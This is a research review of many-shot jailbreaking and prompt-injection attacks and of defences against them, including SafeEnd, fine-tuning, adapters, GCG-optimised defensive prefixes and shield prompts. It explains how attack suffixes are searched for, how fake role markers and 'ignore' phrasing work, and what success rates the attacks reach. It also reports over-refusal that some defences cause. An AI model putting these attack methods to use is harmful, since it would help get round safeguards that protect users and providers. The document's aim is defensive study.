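Adding more examples can make the attack less successful. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of prompts with 32 to 256 harmful examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, success peaked at 63.5% with 64 examples and was lower with more, but on Qwen2.5 7B it rose throughout, from 22.0% to 39.5%. Kim and colleagues found an even earlier peak in Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters turned off. The model complied with 46% of requests after four examples and 31% after 512.

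The peak of 63.5% is hard to reconcile with the zero that Kim and colleagues reported for the same Llama model. The two teams used different requests, examples and judges. Kim and colleagues kept only requests that models had refused without an attack, which would lower their rates. The choice of judge alone can also change the rate greatly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used two methods to score attacks that rely on less common languages. The average success rate was 96.0% when they searched the replies for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model assessed the content. A change in success rate along one team's curve is therefore better evidence than a difference between two teams' rates.

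### Newer models

Commercial models released since Claude 2.0 appear to resist the attack better. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues' tests on HarmBench, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each complied with about 10% of requests. With 256 examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 10.7% and DeepSeek-V3 with 12.1%. Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of HarmBench requests with only 128 examples, though a different judge scored its responses. Attacks that build up over several turns of conversation were much more effective than many-shot prompts, succeeding 36% to 100% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

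These figures have two limitations. First, the success rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 were higher at 256 examples than at 32, and 256 examples of 340 tokens each would fill less than a tenth of a million-token context window, which leaves room for many more. Second, the models date from 2024 and 2025, and public many-shot success rates for any of the flagship models of late 2026 are hard to find.

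Related tests give mixed evidence. In Dai and Patel's experiment, harmful examples swayed Gemma 4 but hardly affected GPT-OSS-20B. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resisted a variety of attacks better when they spent more computation on reasoning, with some important exceptions. Current reasoning models may therefore also do better against long lists of harmful examples, but the study did not test those models.

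Even a published rate would be hard to interpret. Anthropic had already added safeguards against many-shot prompts when it announced the attack in April 2024, and other companies had advance warning. A low success rate through a company's API could mean that the attack strengthens more slowly with added examples on that model, or that a filter catches the prompt before it reaches the model. Only the provider can turn the filter off and measure the difference.

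## Defending a long context

A long context window gives a defender as much room as it gives an attacker, so a provider can fill some of it with refusals or warnings. The provider can also train the model on prompts as long as the attacker's. But a long prompt can weaken a defence by pushing the model towards compliance, as hundreds of harmful examples do, or by burying a short defensive text under other material. A defence that handles one of these problems may still fail against the other.

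### Refusals and warnings against 205 harmful examples

Anil and colleagues tried two kinds of defensive text on Claude 2.0, using 256 harmful questions and many-shot prompts of 8 to 205 examples. For In-Context Defense, they collected 20 more harmful questions, recorded the model's refusals, checked them by hand and placed each question with its refusal before the attack. For the other defence, they added a paragraph before the attack to warn the model that the question might be a trick and tell it that it was free to refuse. They also added a one-sentence reminder after the final question.

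Against 205 harmful examples, the refusals cut the attack success rate only from 61% to 54%, while the warnings cut it to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks.

The counting model from the earlier section would predict this weak result for refusals, since the attacker's examples outnumber the refusals by 185. A deployer could add more refusals, but Anil and colleagues consider it impractical to adjust a defence to the size of each attack. The deployer would have to either recognise a many-shot prompt before responding or attach hundreds of refusals to every request.

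The reason the warnings worked so well is less clear. They differed from the refusals in content, and one of them came after the question. Either difference could explain the result, because the researchers did not test a warning in only one position or refusals at the end. They also did not measure how often the warned model refused harmless requests, and they recommend doing so before anyone relies on the method.

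### Training on attacks of full length

Ackerman and Panickssery combined removing real role markers with fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Once the provider's software removes the real markers, an attacker who writes a fake conversation has to invent substitutes. In the many-shot training prompts, a fake assistant answered 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulted the user 8 to 65 times, and half of those prompts contained invented markers. The training data also included number-sequence puzzles, meant to preserve in-context learning.

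The model was tested with up to 48 examples from four datasets. Two of the datasets had also supplied the training attacks, though the test items were new. The model had not seen the other two. The slopes below show how much the logarithm of the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token changes each time the number of examples doubles, so a negative slope means the attack gets stronger with more examples.

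| Test set | Markers removed | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, used in training | −0.022 | −0.011 | −0.013 |
| Harmful requests, first new set | −0.003 | +0.010 | +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, second new set | −0.007 | +0.002 | +0.001 |
| Insults, used in training | −0.013 | +0.001 | +0.005 |

After fine-tuning, extra examples no longer helped the attacker on three of the four sets. Oddly, the exception was a set the model had trained on.

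The model's actual replies improved too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged that, with 48 examples, the original model replied inappropriately to 44% of the requests in the first set and 96% of the insult prompts. Fine-tuning reduced these rates to 2% and 0%. Removing the markers without fine-tuning reduced the first rate to 1% but the second only to 73%.

Removing markers may protect larger models less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model resisted partly because it could not interpret the invented markers. When Anil and colleagues changed the markers in their own attack, the slope stayed about the same and the attack seemed more effective. They also replaced the markers with unrelated words, such as fruit names. After a few exchanges, the model's activations at those words resembled those at real role markers.

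Ackerman and Panickssery found little sign that training against harmful examples had damaged the model's ability to learn from useful ones. Their fine-tuned model did as well as the original at labelling strings of ones and zeros as odd or even, a task it could learn only from the examples in the prompt. It refused fewer harmless requests than before, and its score on MT-Bench did not change significantly. In long everyday conversations, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The labelling task is also a narrow test of in-context learning, and the number puzzles in the training data may have helped preserve that kind of skill.

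Another version of the training flattened the slopes even more. The researchers also trained the model to predict the fake assistant's replies, hoping it would learn to tell them apart from its own. They dropped the idea because the model might have learned to misbehave.

### Why two teams found different slopes

When Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model against many-shot attacks, the slope barely changed. The amount of training does not explain the difference, because their supervised fine-tuning used about a billion tokens, while 4,000 examples of up to 8,192 tokens each contain at most 33 million.

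Prompt length could explain why the results differ. Anil and colleagues trained their model on attacks with up to ten examples and tested it on attacks with 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested only lengths within the range they had trained on. Their flat slopes show that, within that range, training can stop attacks from becoming more effective as prompts get longer. They don't show whether the slope stays flat beyond it.

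Ackerman and Panickssery instead credit the invented markers in their training data, and report that without them the fine-tuned model did not generalise beyond its training set. They also point out that Anil and colleagues saw no change of slope as their attacks grew to hundreds of examples. But those attacks were on models without this kind of training, so they are weak evidence of how a model trained on 65 examples would respond to 500. A better test would be to train with up to ten examples and invented markers, then test with 30 or more.

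Ackerman and Panickssery estimated how many examples their defence could withstand on the set where the slope stayed negative. Jailbreaks on that set seemed to begin at an NLL of about 1 per token, which is 0 on the logarithmic scale. With 48 examples, the fine-tuned model was at 0.03 on that scale. If it fell by 0.011 with each doubling of the number of examples, it would reach 0 after about 2.7 more doublings, at roughly 300 examples. They give the figure as about 2⁸, or 256, which would take some 32,000 tokens. The estimate is sensitive to small errors. Calculating from the intercept of 0.10 instead gives about 550 examples.

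They project an attack of 32,000 tokens, which would fit easily in a current commercial model with a million-token window, taking up only about 3% of it. They present this length as reassuring because it is four times the context window they give for their model. Kim and colleagues ran the same Llama model with 512 examples, so the projection could be checked directly. If length is what matters, a provider could train on longer attacks, at greater cost.

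### One refusal after the request

SafeEnd, a defence from Chen, Zhang and colleagues, requires no training. It adds one example after the user's request, consisting of a request for help getting round security checks and a short refusal. The example is the same for every model and attack. In their tests, it reduced many-shot jailbreaking to under 5% on four models.

The idea came from measuring how a many-shot prompt changes the model's activations. The researchers took a fixed harmful request, put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples before it, and recorded the activations at the last token. They plotted the activations in two dimensions, using axes fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved steadily as they added examples, and with 16 it lay among the harmless ones. They call this activation drift and found it in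 both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Drift can't fully explain the attack. Qwen's activations had crossed completely to the harmless side by 16 examples, yet it complied with only 22% of requests at 32 examples. Success against Llama peaked at 64 examples and then fell, which steady drift would not explain either.

#### The drift as temporary fine-tuning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues interpret the drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. On their account, reading harmful examples has nearly the same effect on the activations as training on them would, although the stored weights never change. They build on earlier work that describes the effect of each prompt token cᵢ as a small change to an effective weight matrix W:

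Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + (Wᵢ₋₁ ΔA(cᵢ)) A(cᵢ₊₁, …, cₙ, x)ᵀ / ‖A(cᵢ₊₁, …, cₙ, x)‖²

Here x is the request, A is the output of the attention layer for the text in brackets, and ΔA(cᵢ) is the change that token cᵢ makes to that output. Each change starts from the result of the one before.

They then approximate the combined effect of N harmful examples on the request's activations, Z(x), as

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

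where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, meaning the NLL of its harmful reply, η is the size of the training step, and ∇ denotes a gradient with respect to the weights. A refusal example should produce a shift of its own in the opposite direction, and the two should add up:

ΔZ(x) ≈ ΔZ_harm(x) + ΔZ_safe(x)

The second formula follows from defining the new activations as those the model would have after a training step, so the argument assumes the equivalence it is supposed to establish. The formula also divides by N, so if the examples are similar and η is fixed, 200 of them should move the activations about as far as 20 would. The formula therefore does not predict that longer attacks are stronger.

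The last formula has a more basic problem. A token's activations don't depend on later text, so an example placed after the request cannot change the request's activations. It can only affect the text after the example, including the reply.

Direct evidence also counts against treating in-context learning as ordinary training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that a training step over a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, whereas the order of examples in a prompt changes a model's answers. On LLaMA 7B, they found that the two processes differed in how they responded to reordering and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, so the objection doesn't rule out every version of the theory, and Shen and colleagues regard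 the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

#### Results on four models

The defence could work even if the theory behind it is wrong. The table shows success rates on HarmBench for many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo, an attack that starts from an innocent topic and escalates over several turns. In these tests, the In-Context Defense used ten refusals.

| Model | Many-shot, no defence | Many-shot, In-Context Defense | Many-shot, SafeEnd | Crescendo, no defence | Crescendo, SafeEnd |
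|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 55.0% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 34.0% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0% |

SafeEnd also beat two defences that fine-tune the model on attacks. Under the better of those, many-shot attacks still succeeded 25.0% of the time on Llama and 14.5% on Qwen. SafeEnd barely affected ordinary use. Llama's over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, rose from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1 to 77.8.

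#### Where the example goes

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested the refusal example at different positions in Llama's prompt. Many-shot attacks on HarmBench succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% with it after the request. On a second set of requests, the rates were 69.0%, 51.2% and 4.5%.

These results contradict any account in which order is irrelevant, including the counting model and the researchers' own formula, which adds the harmful and safe shifts together. The researchers explain the power of a single refusal by arguing that safety training concentrates refusals in a small region of the model's activations, so that one refusal gives a strong push towards that region. This doesn't explain why the same refusal had little effect at the start of the prompt.

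The large drop when the refusal comes at the end may also have another cause. The harmful request is the last thing the model reads when the refusal is at the start or in the middle, but when the refusal is at the end, the model last reads a different request that the assistant has already refused. The test therefore changed both the order of the examples and the place of the harmful request. The researchers did not try putting the refusal directly before the harmful request, which would have separated the two. The difference between 58.0% and 42.5% does not have this problem, so it is clearer evidence that order matters.

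#### What the model is answering

In a normal conversation, a model that has just refused a request waits for the next message. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do not explain what makes a model that reads one request, then a second request and a refusal, go back and answer the first. If it continued the refusal or wrote something irrelevant, the judge would still record a successful defence.

The scores on ordinary tasks suggest that the model usually returns to the original question, since it could not solve mathematics problems if it ignored them. But it might return only to harmless questions, and it might do so only with a particular arrangement of role markers. A developer using SafeEnd would need to know how to format the added example.

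The undefended rates are also uncertain. The researchers label the main results as tests with 32 harmful examples, but in the text Llama reaches 63.5% at 64 examples, and Qwen reaches 39.5% only at 256, up from 22.0% at 32. The table seems to use each model's highest rate. If so, SafeEnd's benefit for Qwen at 32 examples was about 18 percentage points, not 36. Llama's small benefit from placing the refusal at the start could also disappear, because that test is labelled as using 32 examples too. The improvement from placing the refusal at the end is too large for this discrepancy to account for all of it.

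A more serious limitation is that nobody tested SafeEnd against an attacker who knew how it works. Crescendo adjusts to the model's replies, but it was not designed to beat a defence that adds the same text after every request. An attacker who expected that text could write the request to account for it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave such attackers to future work, so the zeros in the table show only that SafeEnd stops attacks designed without it in mind.

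The provider has one lasting advantage. It assembles the final prompt, so it can always place its own text after the attacker's, however long the attack is.

### How a system prompt loses its effect

A deployer's standing instructions usually come first, in the system prompt, so later text can bury them. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, measured this effect on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model released in 2026. They gave the model an instruction to refuse harmful requests, followed by up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about the history of horses, and ended the prompt with a known jailbreak.

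With no padding in between, the instruction cut the jailbreak's success rate from 56.0% to about 35%. As the padding grew, the benefit shrank, and eventually the model was easier to attack with the instruction than without it.

Lowet and Kurzeja expected the benefit to shrink because the model's attention has to cover more text. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token instruction would receive 1.2% of it with 8,192 tokens of padding and 0.15% with 65,536. Real attention is not even, but the calculation shows how quickly a short instruction's share could fall. This loss of attention doesn't explain the reversal, because an instruction that the model ignored would have no effect in either direction.

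Length also had an uneven effect on the model without an instruction, which resisted the jailbreak 44.8% of the time with no padding, 52.5% with 8,192 tokens and 35.9% with 65,536. This fits the finding in *When Refusals Fail* that longer prompts change refusal rates unpredictably. Lowet and Kurzeja used only one family of jailbreaks in this test because padding alone changed the success of the others too much for a clear comparison.

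As a conversation gets longer, models may become less likely to follow instructions that forbid something, while still following those that require something. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had models work through a simulated software fault under eight formatting rules, with about 10,000 tokens of tool descriptions added to the prompt. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but it included a required reference number every time. Two of the other three models with detailed results showed the same difference, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed almost perfectly throughout.

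Refusing a harmful request also means not doing something, so the result may apply to refusals too. But models receive a lot of training in refusal and none in avoiding bullet points for one particular user, and Gamage did not test whether security rules fade at the same rate. Repeating the rules before they had faded restored compliance, which again supports placing defensive text near the end of the prompt.

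Instructions can still work in long contexts. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when the model combines information from different parts of a long prompt. A system prompt asking the model to consider what harm the combined information could do made all three models tested substantially safer, although its effect on legitimate requests varied. Like the rules that persisted in Gamage's experiment, this instruction told the model to do something, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that this is why it worked.

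Separate safety classifiers also detect less in long texts. In *LongGuard* (2026), the share of unsafe texts that classifiers caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Most of this drop occurred because harmless text diluted the harmful passage. When the researchers filled the space by repeating the harmful passage instead, the detection rate fell only from 85% to 68%. A many-shot prompt made almost entirely of harmful examples is more like the repeated passage, so it should be easier to catch than one harmful request hidden in a long document.

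### Defences that act at every token

A long context cannot bury a defence that sits outside the prompt. Lowet and Kurzeja built small add-ons, which they call constitutional adapters, that change the model's calculation at every token. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 training documents, all stories and advice conversations in which an AI follows the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. It also wrote a similar set based on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. The researchers trained one adapter on each set and subtracted the second from the first to remove what the model had learned only from the documents' style.

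One version of the adapter changes the weights and the other changes the activations. The first replaces a weight matrix W with W + αΔW, where ΔW is the difference between the two add-ons and α sets its strength. The provider can raise α for a suspicious user without retraining. The training documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

In the test with the horse book, the adapters kept working at every length, and so did a simpler steering vector that pushes the activations towards refusal. This is expected, because the provider applies the change as strongly to the last token as to the first. Without padding, the weight version cut the jailbreak's success rate from 56.0% to below 2%.

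It did much less against attacks that unfold over several turns. Crescendo succeeded against the undefended model 99.2% of the time. Lowet and Kurzeja trained the weight version three times with different random seeds, and Crescendo still succeeded between 65% and 83% of the time. With a safety instruction in the system prompt instead, it succeeded 96% of the time. These conversations are difficult to defend partly because earlier concessions stay in the context. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level. That share did not recover when the simulated user's messages became safer, although the researchers caution that accumulated context may not be the only cause.

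The adapters also made the model less useful. Depending on the seed, the weight version raised over-refusal on XSTest from 5% to between 12% and 40%. It also reduced the share of programming tasks the model solved from 45.8% to about 25%. Lowet and Kurzeja call the overall loss of usefulness moderate, but few developers would accept it in a coding assistant. The activation version reduced programming performance less, although its over-refusal rate also varied widely between seeds. Lowet and Kurzeja tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, found smaller and less consistent benefits outside the Qwen model, and did not try attacks optimised against the adapter.

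None of Lowet and Kurzeja's tests used a many-shot prompt. A book about horses can distract a model from an instruction, but it contains no examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Safety training also acts at every token, because it changes the weights, and Anil and colleagues found that enough harmful examples could still overcome it. Ackerman and Panickssery tried to stop many-shot attacks by adding vectors that mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. Weak vectors had no effect, and strong ones disrupted both the attack and the model's use of ordinary context. These vectors represented who was speaking, while Lowet and Kurzeja's adapters represent how an AI should behave, so the failure does not show that an adapter would fail too. Finding out would require testing an adapter against several hundred harmful examples.

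## Adversarial prompts turned into defensive prompts

A provider can use a computer search to produce defensive text instead of writing warnings and example refusals by hand. Two defences from 2024 use a search that was first developed as an attack. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which finds adversarial suffixes for an attacker to append to harmful requests.

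### How the search finds a suffix

The search needs a number to improve. Zou and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood of an opening that agrees to the request and restates it:

L(s) = −log p(y | x, s)

Here x is the harmful request, s is the suffix, and y is an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. The rest of the reply is left open because an answer can take many forms, and a model that has started by agreeing usually carries on. Without the restatement, a suffix could also produce agreement by changing the subject, for example by getting the model to agree to tell a joke.

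Tokens come from a fixed list, so the search can't adjust a suffix by small amounts and has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single replacements, too many to test at every step. GCG narrows them down with the gradient of the loss, which gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would help. The program samples from the most promising replacements, runs the model on each sampled one to measure its true loss, keeps the best, and repeats from the new suffix. It needs the exact measurement because the gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one.

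Computing the gradient requires the weights, because it means working backwards through every layer. Someone who can only query a model has to run the search on an open model and hope that the suffix transfers, meaning that it also works on models not used in the search. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 requests on four open models together. It succeeded on 47% of new requests to GPT-3.5 and 29% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Claude 2. One explanation they offer for the high GPT rates is that Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

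Transfer to newer commercial models looks much weaker. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes from a small Qwen model kept part of their effect on larger Qwen models but almost never worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The same search with refusal as the target

A provider can turn GCG into a defence by setting the target output y to a refusal and using the search to edit text that the provider controls. The provider then adds the optimised text, called a defensive prefix, to every request to keep the model refusing harmful ones. Despite the name, the text can also go after the request.

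Since a safety-trained model already refuses most plain harmful requests, the search has to include attacks. In Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, write the problem as one minimisation inside another. With the prefix d written out, it is:

min over d of L_refuse(x*, d), where x* = argmin over x′ in A(x) of L_comply(x′, d)

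A(x) is the set of jailbroken versions of request x. The inner step picks the version most likely to make the model comply despite the current prefix, and the outer step changes the prefix to make a refusal more likely. Zhou and colleagues call this a minimax objective because the provider minimises its worst-case loss. This description is exact only if the model has two possible replies, one refusal and one compliant answer. With more than two, the attack that makes compliance most likely may not be the one that makes refusal least likely.

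Prompt Adversarial Tuning (PAT), from Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, updates an attack text and a defensive prefix in turn, both with GCG. The attack update lowers the loss on an agreeing opening. The defence update lowers a weighted sum:

α · L(harmless request, helpful answer) + (1 − α) · L(attacked request, refusal)

Without the harmless term, the search could settle on a prefix that makes the model refuse everything.

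The entries below are invented numbers that illustrate one round. Each is the negative log-likelihood of a refusal, so the provider wants it low and the attacker wants it high.

| | Attack text A | Attack text B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix 1 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| Prefix 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose the provider starts with prefix 1 and the attacker with text A. If the model has only one way of refusing, it refuses 82% of the time (e^−0.2). The attack update switches to text B, which lowers refusals to 10%. The defence update then switches to prefix 2, which raises them to 50%. Neither side can now gain by switching alone. Prefix 2 does worse than prefix 1 against text A, but its worst-case loss is 0.7 instead of 2.3.

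The harmless term can reverse that choice. If the loss on harmless requests is 0.1 with prefix 1 and 1.2 with prefix 2, prefix 2 still has the lower total against text B when α is 0.5 (0.95 versus 1.20). When α is 0.8, prefix 1 has the lower total (0.54 versus 1.10), although the model then refuses text B only 10% of the time.

A prefix that is best against two attacks may fail against a third. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may weaken if a new attack is stronger than those used in the search for the prefix. Their theorem wrongly implies the opposite, because its guaranteed improvement grows with the probability that the new attack is stronger.

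### What the prefixes achieved in 2024

Zhou and colleagues optimised a 20-token text, placed after the user's message, on Llama 2 7B. They used 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack: GCG, hand-written jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Mo and colleagues optimised a 15-token text, placed before the message, using 25 harmful requests and 100 ordinary questions that people had typed into Bing. They optimised a separate prefix for each open model below. For the GPT models, they used a prefix optimised on two sizes of Vicuna.

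Both teams tested PAIR, with these success rates:

| Target model | No defence (Zhou) | RPO | No defence (Mo) | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (13B for RPO, 7B for PAT) | 82% | 16% | 79% | 1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 0% | 60% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 6% | 34% | 2% |

The table shows that defensive text can transfer to closed models, as attack suffixes did earlier. RPO also reduced GCG's success rate to 0% on all six models in this test. The table can't show which defence is better, because the undefended rates for Llama 2 7B are too far apart.

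RPO reduced attack success much less on HarmBench, which covers more kinds of request. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4 fell only from 33.8% to 31.2% there, even though PAIR was one of the attacks used in the search. Averaged over six attacks, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.7% against GPT-4 and from 48.0% to 29.6% against Vicuna. Even in the easier test, hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against Vicuna 70% of the time, down from 79%.

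Both defences appeared to reduce performance in ordinary use only slightly. With RPO, GPT-4's score on MT-Bench fell from 9.32 to 9.20 and Vicuna's from 6.57 to 5.96. With PAT, GPT-4's score fell from 9.32 to 8.77, and GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 64.6 to 60.8. These tests barely measure over-refusal, but Zhou and colleagues reported that their defensive text caused no unnecessary refusals.

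Both teams also tested attackers who knew the defence. Zhou and colleagues found that PAIR's success rate against Vicuna rose only slightly, from 16% to 20%. Mo and colleagues found larger increases against Vicuna with PAT, from 1% to 23% for GCG and from 5% to 37% for AutoDAN, a similar search that favours readable text. They argue that a provider can keep its prefix secret and that resisting fully informed attackers is an ideal rather than a practical goal.

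### Later evaluations

The results have not held up well. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defences, including RPO, in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

RPO also did poorly against attacks that were not adapted to it. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), compared 16 defences. On Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the average success of nine attacks and the over-refusal rate on XSTest:

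| Defence | Attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% |
| RPO | 10.0% | 57.2% |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| In-Context Defense | 20.2% | 7.2% |

Self-Reminder, a hand-written instruction to answer responsibly, beat RPO's optimised text on both measures. It also did so on Qwen3.5-4B in a test without jailbreaks. In that test, RPO raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 3.7% to 4.0%, and raised over-refusal from 2.4% to 16.0%. With Self-Reminder, the figures were 1.0% and 4.8%.

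The comparison may be unfair to RPO on response time. RPO averaged 150 seconds on Llama, against 14 without a defence. Twenty extra tokens can't explain that difference, so the implementation probably did more than add a fixed text. But the over-refusal is unsurprising, because RPO's search used only harmful requests and had no term for harmless ones. Mia and colleagues did not test PAT, which has such a term. However, PAT's harmless examples were everyday search questions, so its prefix may still make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

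*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a separate review, found that hand-written reminders helped Llama more than Mistral, probably because Mistral's safety training is weaker. Mo and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Self-Reminder cut average attack success on Llama 2 from 32.6% to 1.4% but left Vicuna's rate at 70.8%. PAT's prefix cut Vicuna's rate to 1.8%. An optimised prefix may therefore be most useful on a model that barely responds to a hand-written reminder, although RPO's failure against hand-written jailbreaks on Vicuna counts against this.

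In a newer version of the idea, the prefix need not be text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places five vectors before the input, where the model would normally receive the vectors for five tokens. A vector can take any value, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust it without swapping tokens. Half of the training examples contained injected instructions. For every example, the target was the undefended model's own answer to the clean input, which preserves normal behaviour much as PAT's harmless term does.

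On the largest test, the vectors cut the success rate of hand-written injections to 0.24%, averaged over four models. Fine-tuning did about as well, while the other prompt-level defences left the rate above 11%. Against injections optimised with GCG, the vectors cut the rate only from 95.2% to 48.8%. Providers can also change a model's weights to obstruct the search for adversarial prompts. *Snare* (2026) does this with fine-tuning that leads the search into misleading dead ends.

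### Reusing the attacker's phrasing

Defenders can also turn hand-written attacks around. A typical prompt injection has two parts: a phrase that gets the model to drop its earlier instructions, and the attacker's own instruction. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, keep the phrase, which they call a shield prompt, and follow it with the user's original instruction. The full prompt then runs:

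original instruction + outside text + injection + shield prompt + original instruction

They tried four techniques:

- **Deletion characters** imitate deleting the preceding text.
- **An ignore instruction** tells the model to disregard everything before it.
- **A fake reply** makes the earlier task look finished.
- **A fake exchange** does the same with the model's real role markers. In the defensive version, an invented assistant turn reports an injection and an invented user turn confirms the original instruction.

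The table shows how often an injection combining the first three techniques succeeded. In the direct test, the user supplies the injected text. In the indirect test, the injected text arrives with retrieved material. The Sandwich defence repeats the trusted instruction at the end without attack phrasing, so its results show roughly how much of the benefit comes from repetition alone.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B, direct | Qwen2 7B, direct | Llama 3 8B, indirect | Qwen2 7B, indirect |
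|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9% | 100% | 86.0% | 100% |
| Sandwich | 49.5% | 67.8% | 21.3% | 34.6% |
| Ignore instruction | 27.4% | 16.3% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| Fake exchange | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Repetition clearly works better as a defence when the attack phrasing is added. This was also true on GPT-4o, where the ignore instruction cut the combined attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, while Sandwich cut it to 38%. On Llama 3, the ignore instruction cut the success rate of GCG-optimised injections from 87% to 12%. Accuracy on questions without an injection rose slightly, perhaps because the model read the question again after the passage.

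#### Does a strong attack make a strong defence?

Chen, Li and colleagues found that techniques that were more effective in attack also tended to be more effective in defence, with one exception. The table uses their direct-injection results to check this. For each technique, it shows the success rate as an attack with no defence in place, and the average success rate of five attacks when the same technique is used as the defence.

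| Technique | Llama 3: as attack | Llama 3: attacks that get past it | Qwen2: as attack | Qwen2: attacks that get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion characters | 54.8% | 26.6% | 90.9% | 34.9% |
| Fake reply | 64.9% | 14.5% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Ignore instruction | 74.5% | 15.1% | 85.1% | 10.8% |
| Fake exchange | 98.1% | 5.1% | 100% | 6.6% |

On Llama 3, the rankings of phrases as attacks and as defences nearly match. On Qwen2, deletion characters are a stronger attack than the ignore instruction but by far the weakest defence. This is partly because the success rate against an undefended model is a poor measure of what a phrase contributes. Injections with no special phrasing succeeded 74% of the time on Qwen2, so most of the 90.9% success rate with deletion characters can't be attributed to them. The Llama 3.1 results can't settle whether stronger attacks make stronger defences, because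 the published figures for two of the defences are identical against all five attacks, which looks like a copying error.

There is still good reason to expect a link, because in both cases the phrase is meant to make the model ignore what came before and follow what comes next. If the model can't tell who wrote the phrase, wording that works well for an attacker should also work well for a defender, who has the added advantage of coming last. However, four techniques tested on a few small models are thin evidence for a general rule.

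The reasoning also doesn't apply to jailbreaks. After an injection, the provider has a legitimate instruction to restore, but in a jailbreak the user's own request is the problem, so repeating it would help the attacker.

### One request or every request

The same GCG procedure can raise compliance or refusal depending on its target, so optimised text largely fits the definition of a shared mechanism. But defence is harder, because a provider needs one text that works for every harmful request and every attack, while an attacker needs only a suffix that works for one request.

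An adversarial suffix does not have to be tailored to a request to work on it. On Llama 2 7B, suffixes that Zou and colleagues optimised for single requests succeeded 56% of the time, while a single suffix optimised for 25 requests succeeded on 84% of 100 new ones. Searching over many requests may steer GCG towards something general about how the model refuses. One short text can affect the model's response to nearly any harmful request, and a provider needs a defensive prompt with the same reach.

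A bigger difference is that a defensive prompt has to preserve the model's answers to harmless requests. An attacker doesn't care whether a suffix ruins the answers to other people's questions, so the attack loss has one term. A provider's text accompanies every request, and most requests are harmless. Mo and colleagues found that a smaller α improved safety but made the model less useful.

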